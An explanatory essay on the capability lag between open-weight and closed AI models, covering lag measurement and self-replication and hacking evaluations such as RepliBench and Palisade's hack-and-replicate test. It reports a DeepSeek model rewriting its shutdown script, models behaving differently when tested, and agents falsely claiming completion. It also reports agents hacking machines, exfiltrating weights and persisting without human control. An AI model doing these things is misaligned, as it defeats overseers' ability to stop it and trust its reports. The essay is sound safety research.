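# The gap between open-weight and closed-weight AI models on dangerous autonomous tasks, and what it implies for release policy

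## What are open-weight models, and which dangerous autonomous tasks are at issue?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes its weights online. These are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so other people can use the model only through a service such as a chat site. Anthropic's Claude models and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026).

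Closed models have so far been stronger than open-weight models, which have reached the same level some months later. This delay is called the lag. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, estimated the lag for hacking at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Hacking is one of a handful of tasks that could do serious harm and that AI systems can increasingly carry out by themselves. Developers and governments therefore have to decide whether the weights of such systems should be made public.

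### What a download contains

A language model is a mathematical function that takes text and uses numbers called weights to compute a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights, first so that the model predicts a huge body of existing text well, and then, in a phase developers call post-training, so that it produces answers and actions that score well. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the model means doing arithmetic with them and the input text.

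GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its w is a list of 753 billion numbers, according to its model card on Hugging Face, a public site for model files. At two bytes per number, w takes up about 1.5 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running a model this large takes specialised hardware, though Hedlin points out that other open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month.

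AISI lists several good reasons to want a model's weights. A hospital or bank, for example, can run the model privately, so no data goes back to the developer. The user pays only for computing, and no provider can change or withdraw the model once it is in use. Some safety research also requires the weights.

Holders can also round the model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper machines, or train it further, which can change its abilities a great deal. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes all of its gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, made Kimi K3.1 Pro by post-training the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power. Few outsiders could afford to do this, but the example is a reason not to treat a published model's abilities as fixed at release.

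"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can study or repeat the training. Very few current models meet that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none described its training data as fully as the standard open-source definition requires. The missing data is a real loss to science, but people don't need it to run the models.

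Licences also vary. Lambert says GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models carry the permissive MIT licence, while Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to it and earn above a threshold, and GLM-5.3 requires a security review of companies above $10 billion. Such terms may influence large firms but are unlikely to deter criminals.

With a closed model, the user sends text over the internet, usually through a programming interface (API), and receives text back. The weights stay on the developer's machines, so the developer can watch for abuse, block requests, ban accounts and withdraw the model. The terms "open-weight" and "closed-weight" describe models rather than companies, since many companies both publish weights and offer hosted access. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes how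 DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloads.

A model becomes open-weight only when its developer publishes the weights, and until then it is, for practical purposes, closed. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October 2026, when Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that it was not yet open-weight. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Dataconomy reported that Z.ai gave GLM-5.2 to paying subscribers before releasing the weights. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

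### Agents and harnesses

A model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs surrounding software, called a harness, which supplies tools, memory and repeated turns. The model and the harness together are called an agent. The harness gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and adds the result to the text, and the model uses that result to write its next command. This loop continues until the task is finished or the agent reaches a limit on time, turns or money.

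In one of Moonshot's internal tests, a harmless example of autonomous work, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to build a simulator of human walking on top of an open-source anatomical model with 296 skeletal parts and 402 muscle parts. Over 167 assignments and 420 reviews, the agent wrote the software, trained a controller to move the figure, examined the failures and revised the controller. The figure at first collapsed within seconds, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds with alternating strides. When one way of improving the arm movements kept failing, the agent stopped adjusting it and ran experiments on the simulator instead. Such work differs from answering a question because nobody wrote out these steps in advance.

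Harness settings affect what an agent achieves. For one benchmark of work at a computer's command line, Z.ai allowed GLM-5.3 up to 600 turns and ten hours per task in an isolated software environment. On ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking tasks, the same model's result rose from 105 to 130 when Z.ai raised the time limit from two hours to six. A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness with particular limits, and a determined user may set higher limits than the testers did. Harnesses are also easy to obtain. Z.ai ran many of its tests in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own closed models.

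### The tasks at issue

Autonomous replication means an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. It has to find a machine with enough computing power, gain access by paying or breaking in, transfer the weights, install the software that runs them, and start the copy. An agent built on a closed model would first have to steal its own weights from the developer, while one built on an open-weight model can download them from a public website and so needs less skill to replicate.

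In autonomous hacking, an agent finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems over many linked steps, with no person directing it. AISI measures this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Answering questions about security or finding a single flaw is a narrower task. An agent may know how to do each step in a long attack but lose track of what it is doing partway through.

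The third task is long unsupervised work, especially AI research. In PostTrainBench, one of the tests Z.ai reports, an agent has to train a base model to perform better. Such work is useful and mostly harmless in itself. The concern is that an agent that does it well could strengthen AI systems, perhaps including its own successors, faster than people can check the results.

### Misuse and loss of control

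All of these tasks raise two worries. One is that a person misuses the model, for example by telling an agent to break into a company. The other is that an agent acts outside human control and pursues something nobody asked for. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, according to *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, a summary from the policy research institute IISD.

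DeepSeek drew a similar line in a risk policy that it posted on 3 December 2026. The document had disappeared from its website by the following day, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). 赵 (2026) reported in the *Beijing News* article *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* that the company defines loss of control as a state in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, and that it lists self-replication, self-improvement and the independent building of AI systems under that heading. The policy puts hacking in a separate category. These categories can overlap, since a criminal could order an agent to replicate, and an agent outside human control might well hack.

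Misuse and loss of control call for different evidence. A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. Misuse requires only capability and compliance, because the human supplies the intention. Loss of control requires both capability and propensity, since a model that could copy itself to another machine but never tries to will not spread on its own.

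*PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure use dangerous tools, found that propensity was largely unconnected to capability, so more capable models were not reliably safer. The two are also measured differently. More capability means more success, whereas a tendency such as risk aversion can be too weak or too strong. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) therefore places each tendency on a scale from −3 to +3 and marks an interval on that scale for each test item.

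Propensity is also the harder of the two to establish. Models can reason about whether they are being tested, and *Instrumental Choices* (2026) warns that they may behave differently when they do. An artificial scenario may also show only that a model is role-playing. Results can also depend on the provider's filters. ChinaTechNews reported that in tests by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script that would shut it down 40% of the time without the filters and 12% with them. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can leave out such filters and can retrain the model to change its tendencies. A reassuring propensity result for an open-weight model therefore applies to the version its developer published, but may not apply to versions that other people make from it.

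Most of the evidence on the gap between open-weight and closed models is about capability. This evidence is directly relevant to misuse, but to only half of the question about loss of control.

### The models

The table lists, by date, the few models that appear repeatedly in the comparisons. For open-weight models, the date is when the weights were released. Two of these dates are approximate. AISI says DeepSeek V4 Pro arrived five months after Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests April 2026. Qwen3.6, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came out between Qwen3.5, which Lambert dates to February, and Qwen3.8, which Z.ai was using for comparison in August.

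| Date | Model | Developer | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | closed |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | closed |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | closed |
| about April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | open |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | closed |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed |
| between February and August 2026 | Qwen3.6 | Alibaba | open |
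| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | open |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | closed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | open |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open |
| by October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | closed |
| by October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | open |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | open |
| December 2026 | Ergo | Amazon | open |

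The last three open-weight entries are newer than most of the published safety tests. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the French company's release of Large 4. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) confirmed that the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro are on Hugging Face. Amazon (2026) published Ergo on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that, on a general index of ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model on 3 December and Ergo was the strongest American one. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models. Raschka counted only models that the public can use, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they have not released.

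### The policy question

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can switch the model off, but it can't do this once it has published the weights, because it has no way to find the copies on private machines. For this reason, AISI describes the risk of misuse from publishing a dangerously capable model as irreversible.

The lag seems to partly reduce the risk of publishing weights. If closed models reached a given level of hacking ability half a year earlier, defenders have had half a year to use them to find and repair weaknesses, and the world has had some experience of what the ability leads to. But people gained that experience with models that developers could monitor, and the open-weight version comes without that control. The lag also only delays the danger. If it is L months, open-weight models reach any given dangerous level L months after closed models do. So a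 developer about to publish weights, or a government deciding whether to allow it, has to judge whether L months are enough to prepare for a release that nobody can undo, and whether the answer holds for every capability that closed models go on to acquire.

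## How is the gap measured, and how large is it overall?

Estimates made in 2026 put the best open-weight models two to ten months behind the best closed ones on general ability. Much of that spread comes from how people calculate the gap and which tests they choose, and the underlying scores agree more closely than the estimates do.

### Lag and score gap

On any given day, the lag is the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open-weight model, and the score gap is how many more points the best closed model scores than the best open-weight one. On a graph of best scores over time, the lag is the horizontal distance between the closed and open-weight lines, and the score gap is the vertical distance.

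The score gap and the lag can move independently. When a closed developer releases a much stronger model, the score gap widens immediately but the lag doesn't change. Three months without any releases would add three months to the lag and leave the score gap the same.

Raschka gives an example of both the score gap and the time lag, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level on 1 September. The lag was therefore 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, although neither model had changed.

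The lag drops when a better open-weight model comes out, then grows by one day each day until the next one. If it is *l* days at one release and the next improvement takes *T* days to arrive, the average over that period is *l* + *T*/2. Raschka's figures are for the day of release, when the lag is shortest. They are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The usual lag should be somewhat longer.

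### Epoch AI's daily average

The research group Epoch AI avoids the problem by averaging over every day in a period. It maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. In May 2026 it estimated the lag in four steps:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, take the open-weight model with the highest score so far.
2. Go back through the models that have held the overall lead, and find the latest date on which the leader was not significantly better than that open-weight model.
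3. Count the days since that date.
4. Average the counts over the whole period.

Every score is an estimate, so the second step needs a rule for "significantly better". Epoch uses a method called the bootstrap. It draws benchmark results at random from its full collection, putting each one back before the next draw, so some results appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates every model's score from the new collection and repeats the process many times. If the open-weight model beats the older leader in at least 5% of these collections, Epoch treats it as having caught up.

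The average lag was four months, and the average score gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11). Mozilla also found a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a score gap of about 7 points for the period since January 2023.

The 5% rule favors open-weight models, since a model that loses 94 comparisons out of 100 still counts as level. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew from four months to six. Neither rule is ideal. In Epoch's table, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scores 149.94 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which is eight months older, scores 150.00. Under the stricter rule, GLM-5.1 had not caught up with GPT-5, though the difference seems too small to matter. But the 5% rule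 is easier to meet when the scores are uncertain, so an open-weight model that few people had tested would look closer to the frontier for that reason alone.

Six months is probably closer than four to what most people mean by the lag. Epoch compares its 8-point score gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. It would be odd if open-weight models could cover the same distance in four months.

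### CAISI's scale

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, measures general ability with a technique from school testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

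The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities θ. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks, then reports ability on a scale where 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds. On any given task, a model *D* points behind another has 10^(−*D*/400) times the other model's odds of success.

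If an open-weight model is 200 points behind the leader, its odds of solving a task are 10^(−0.5), or about 0.32, times the leader's. On a task that the leader solves half the time, the leader's odds are 1, so the open-weight model's odds are 0.32 and it succeeds 0.32/1.32 = 24% of the time. It succeeds 74% of the time on an easier task that the leader solves 90% of the time, and about 3% of the time on a harder one that the leader solves 10% of the time. The same score gap therefore reduces the success rate by less than a fifth on the easier task and by about two-thirds on the harder one.

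When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it scored the model at 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 at 999, and GPT-5.5 at 1260. The 460-point gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 means that DeepSeek's model had about one fourteenth of GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task, and would solve about 7% of the tasks on which GPT-5.5 had an even chance.

In spring, CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5 and put the lag at about eight months. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, the leading open-weight model at the time matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The two-month difference may not mean that the lag shrank, because CAISI had also changed its tests. The July figure came from fifteen benchmarks that didn't include ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles from the spring tests on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 79%.

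A change like that matters because the technique represents each model's ability on all tasks with a single number, θ. If an open-weight model matches its rivals on science questions but trails badly on long programming tasks, its θ falls somewhere in between, at a point that depends on the mix of tasks. In the spring evaluation, CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, but another sensible set of weights would have produced a different lag.

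### Why the estimates differ

CAISI and Epoch both placed the leading open-weight models of April 2026 close to GPT-5, and their estimates of the gap, eight months and four, differ largely because they count it differently. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch's index, a little above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). CAISI usually counts from the release of the closed model that an open-weight one most resembles, which would put Kimi K2.6 more than eight months behind. Raschka counts from the release of the first closed model that matched or beat it, which gives five months. Epoch's 5% rule can move the starting date later still.

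The choice of tests explains much of the rest. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing any results and included two tests whose questions are not public. Developers have an incentive to choose tests that flatter their models, and even an honest list tends to reflect what the developer worked on. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but the same caution applies because the list of benchmarks was Moonshot's own.

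Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions can leak into a model's training data, and developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble them. *How far behind are open models* (2026), by the team that runs WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, tries to measure how much this matters. It takes nine public and eight private benchmarks and marks a series of score thresholds on each, usually five percentage points apart. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each.

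The current lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. This large difference fits the contrast between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. The analysis is rough in places, since some older scores came from the developers themselves and Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial decisions about which data points to accept. Several of the "private" tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and ARC-AGI questions have been sent to closed models through their developers' own services. Both exposures could have raised closed models' scores and so exaggerated the private lag, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it, because PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published, also shows a large gap.

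### The gap depends on the task

CAISI's July results compare GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger closed model, on several kinds of work. The last column below gives the odds ratio for each pair of scores. This conversion is crude because the tasks within a benchmark vary in difficulty, but it accounts for how little two scores near 100% can differ.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Ratio of odds |
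|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science questions, multiple choice | 91.4% | 92.9% | 1.2 |
| FrontierScience | science olympiad problems | 74.5% | 83.0% | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | repairing faults in real software projects | 75.3% | 89.6% | 2.8 |
| PortBench (non-public) | rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 5.6 |

Both models scored at least 95% on three high-school mathematics contests, and GLM-5.2 was nominally ahead on one. Those contests can no longer separate strong models, so an index that gives them much weight will make the gap look small.

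The gap is widest on PortBench, where the model has to work as an agent, writing code, running it and correcting its own mistakes. PortBench is also the only non-public test in the table, so it is unclear how much of GLM-5.2's deficit comes from the length of the work and how much from the lack of practice material. GLM-5.2 scored no higher on it than DeepSeek V4 Pro (43.8%) and well below the 60% that CAISI had measured for Opus 4.6. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

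The same pattern appeared a model generation earlier. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, but seven points behind it on SWE-Bench Verified.

Autonomous replication, hacking and AI research all look more like PortBench than like a multiple-choice exam, and people who carry them out in the real world will rarely have an answer key to train on. The lag measured by general indexes is therefore likely to be too short for these tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch's index for hacking, seems to support this.

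### Time horizons and AI research

The research organisation METR measures autonomous work directly. It gives agents software, machine-learning and security tasks, and times human experts on most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a human needs. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work in human time, and the agent usually finishes much faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the estimates apply to tidy tasks with automatic scoring, and that agents do worse on messier ones.

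In June 2025 METR published results for six DeepSeek and Qwen models. The table sets the DeepSeek ones beside closed models of the time.

| Model | Released | Weights | 50% horizon in minutes (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new version) | October 2024 | closed | 29 (13–58) |
| o1 | December 2024 | closed | 39 (18–82) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | open | 18 (9–35) |
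| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | open | 27 (14–51) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | closed | 54 (28–89) |
| o3 | April 2025 | closed | 92 (46–169) |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | open | 31 (13–64) |

The best open-weight model of May 2025 thus fell between closed models from the previous October and December, a lag of six or seven months. Its horizon was a third of o3's, but the intervals are so wide that even its interval and o3's overlap. The lag could easily be a few months longer or shorter.

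METR added Kimi K2 Thinking to its time-horizon estimates in November 2025. A reader's comment under *how far behind are open models* gives the model's horizon as 58 minutes, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR has estimated that the horizon of leading models has doubled about every 4.3 months since 2023. At that pace, the leading models' horizon would be about 2.6 times as long as that of a model six months behind, and 3.6 times as long as that of a model eight months behind.

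Every model that METR added between January and May 2026 was closed-weight. In January, METR (2026) also enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a human eight hours or longer, so the older open-weight figures are not strictly comparable with the newer closed-weight ones. The leading closed-weight models are also becoming too capable for the tests. METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the abilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

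Evidence on AI research is older and narrower. In the WeirdML benchmark, a model writes machine-learning code for 19 unusual problems, with five attempts at each. The 2025 results in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* showed that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 and, eleven months after o1-preview, had still not matched the jump it made. The problems are small and self-contained, and they test only one part of research. The results are therefore little evidence of whether an agent can choose a promising experiment or run a project for a week.

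### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between open-weight and closed models is narrowing. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began each era. For reasoning models this took 8.5 months, from o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1-0528. For agents it took 4.8 months if the era began with Claude Opus 4.5, or six months if it began with GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time halves with each era.

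Three eras is a small sample, and the halving pattern fits the agent era only if that era starts with Opus 4.5. The catch-up dates also depend on the tests. DeepSeek-R1-0528 matched o1-preview on Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, but on WeirdML neither it nor any other open-weight model had caught up with the o1 generation by the following summer. The group's current benchmarks also seem to overstate open-weight models' abilities. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on them, but the group still prefers Fable for its own daily work.

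By contrast, the threshold analysis found that the lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Both results can be right, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models take to match one fixed model, while the threshold analysis tracks the whole frontier. Open-weight models could match the first model of an era quickly but fall further behind later ones.

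Kimi K3.1 Pro may have narrowed the gap in autumn 2026. Its release-day lag of 64 days is the shortest Raschka quotes. In October Willison reported that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other general index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, and noted that no model about to become open-weight had come so close to the top. Earlier experience suggests waiting for non-public tests of long agentic work before concluding much from these results.

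All of these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level that open-weight models have now. A government deciding how to prepare wants to know when open-weight models will reach the level that closed models have now, and nobody can measure that until it happens. Forecasts based on past lags will be too early if the lag is growing and too late if it is shrinking.

### Which way the errors run

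Practice on public benchmarks makes the gap look smaller than it is, and so does leaving out closed models that their developers have not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, and they estimate that 114 days passed between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. Moonshot, by contrast, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro twelve days after it began selling access. A lag of four months between public models could therefore correspond to seven months or more between what the leading closed developers have built and what anyone can download. The public lag is still often the relevant one for defenders outside those companies, because they can't use unreleased models.

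By contrast, testers often put less effort into getting the best performance from open-weight models (weak elicitation), which can make the gap look larger. METR spent about one workday on each DeepSeek and Qwen model and warned that the models might do much better with other harnesses. Small details can matter. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends.

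Faulty hosting can also lower open-weight models' scores. Testers with private questions often run Chinese models through outside companies that promise not to keep the data, and some of those companies run the models with subtle faults. This could account for part of the larger lag on private benchmarks. It is unlikely to explain CAISI's results, because CAISI ran the weights on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce the developers' published scores.

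CAISI's tests also limit how much text an agent may process, and they don't adjust that limit for price. V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and cost. Someone with a fixed budget could give a cheap model more attempts than the test did. They could also train it further for the task, which none of these comparisons cover.

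Finally, CAISI tested the closed models in July with their system-level safeguards (the developers' filters and monitoring) switched off. Refusals trained into the open and closed models stayed in place. The filters would hardly have mattered for questions about physics or rewriting a program, but they matter a great deal for hacking. Members of the public get less hacking help from a closed model than its score suggests, which isn't true for people who use downloaded weights.

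## Are closed models better at copying themselves?

The strongest closed models have been better than open-weight ones at the tasks involved in replication. In the most direct comparison, from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse, and the best open-weight model did so in 33%. But Opus 4.6 has no access to its own weights, so it was copying someone else's model, while the open-weight model was copying itself. By October, an open-weight model was completing a different, simplified test nearly every time.

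### The early tests

An AI system can make an independent copy of itself only if it can access its own weights. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) therefore worked mainly with open-weight models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. An agent built on a closed model such as OpenAI's o1 could copy its harness to a new machine, but the original and the copy would both stop if OpenAI switched off its server.

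The group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each of 32 models ten attempts to copy itself to a target machine, which the agent had permission to use. Without being told how, the agent had to log in, transfer its code and weights, install and start the model, and start the harness. An attempt succeeded if the new model and harness ran on the target and answered queries. Eleven models succeeded, including one with 14 billion weights, which is small enough to run on a personal computer. The success rate rose with size, from 10% at 14 billion weights (95% confidence interval about 2 to 40%) to 70% at 123 billion (about 40 to 89%). The trend is believable, but the individual rates are very imprecise because each model had only ten attempts.

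OpenAI and Google had recently tested their own, stronger models on parts of the replication process and reported that they could do only a few. The tests differed too much for these results to show that weaker open-weight models had overtaken closed ones. The companies published little about their harnesses, while Pan and colleagues built one that made the model list what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead. Their task also didn't require the model to break into another machine. It mostly involved copying files, installing software and fixing errors, which takes real work but much less than spreading across the internet would. The study is good evidence that open-weight models could already do the copying in early 2025, but it didn't test any closed models for comparison.

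AISI took the opposite approach and tested the parts of replication separately. *RepliBench*, by Black, Stickland and colleagues, which came out in April 2025, divides replication into four capabilities:

- obtaining resources, meaning money or computing power;
- getting model weights out of a protected environment;
- deploying a copy on new machines;
- persisting there, without people regaining control.

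*RepliBench* has 86 tasks in 20 families. In one, an agent signs up for a cloud computing account, and in another it has to fool a simple identity check. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants in 9 families.

Pass@10 is a generous measure: the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which exceeds 50% once *p* is above about 6.7%. A model could therefore pass the 50% mark on a task that it usually fails. Such a low success rate may be good enough for a person who can try again, but it matters more for an agent that has to complete many steps in a row unnoticed.

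AISI also noted that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but a model that can do them may still fail to put them together. If a process has eight stages and an agent gets through each one 90% of the time, it completes all eight in only 43% of runs. Some of the failures had little to do with ability. A few models claimed to have finished without doing anything, and others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on.

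AISI then tracked 11 of the 20 families over time. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power but still struggled to deploy copies and keep access to the machines. AISI charts open-weight and closed models together, without naming them or giving a separate rate for the open-weight ones. The rise from 5% to 60% therefore shows how much the best models improved, but can't be used to estimate the gap between open-weight and closed models.

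*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight and closed-weight models, and the open-weight one, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, did better than most. It passed all five tasks, as did two of Google's Gemini models. Grok 4 passed three, and GPT-5 and all three Claude models passed two each.

This is weak evidence that GLM-4.5 was better at replication. The tasks were small, such as copying a program file or keeping a process running, and none involved model weights. The test machines had about 1 gigabyte of disk space and a network allowance of about 10 megabytes, so a useful language model would not have fit. GPT-5 is very unlikely to have failed for lack of skill, since it took full control of a target machine in 45 of 47 runs in a later experiment. Caution or the indirect wording of the prompts seems a more likely reason. The benchmark's overall score is even harder to interpret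 because it also rewards speed and stealth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks but tied for first place with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed five.

### The Palisade experiment

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, ran what it believes is the first test that combines hacking with self-copying. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), published on 7 May, describes the test.

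Each run used two isolated machines. The agent worked from the first, which also held a set of model weights. The second had suitable chips and ran a web application that the researchers had built with a single weakness. They gave the agent the second machine's address and told it to take over that machine and set up a working model there. They did not tell it what the weakness was or help it after the run began.

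The researchers tracked eight milestones. The first four cover the break-in: finding the application, getting login details, logging in, and gaining full control of the machine. The other four cover the copying: finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the software that runs the model, and getting an answer from it. A run counted as a success if the new model answered requests, even if it didn't go on to attack anything else.

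The table shows results for the first target. The rates exclude runs in which the model refused. The intervals are calculated from the counts using the Wilson method, which suits small samples. In the Qwen names, "27B" means 27 billion weights.

| Model | Weights | Released | Working copies / runs without refusal | Rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | closed | May 2025 | 2 / 36 | 6% (2–18) |
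| Claude Opus 4.5 | closed | November 2025 | 6 / 37 | 16% (8–31) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | February 2026 | 29 / 36 | 81% (65–90) |
| GPT-5 | closed | August 2025 | 0 / 47 | 0% (0–8) |
| GPT-5.1 | closed | November 2025 | 0 / 85 | 0% (0–4) |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | March 2026 | 12 / 36 | 33% (20–50) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open | by May 2026 | 9 / 47 | 19% (10–33) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | open | by May 2026 | 0 / 25 | 0% (0–13) |
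| Qwen3.6-35B | open | by May 2026 | 4 / 31 | 13% (5–29) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | open | by May 2026 | 16 / 48 | 33% (22–47) |

The closed models improved very fast. Anthropic's went from 6% to 81% in nine months, with most of the gain in the last three, and OpenAI's went from 0% to 33% in seven. When the best closed and open models are compared, only Opus 4.6's large lead over every Qwen model is beyond reasonable doubt. Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4 both scored 33%. Their intervals cover almost the same range, and either model could be considerably better than the other.

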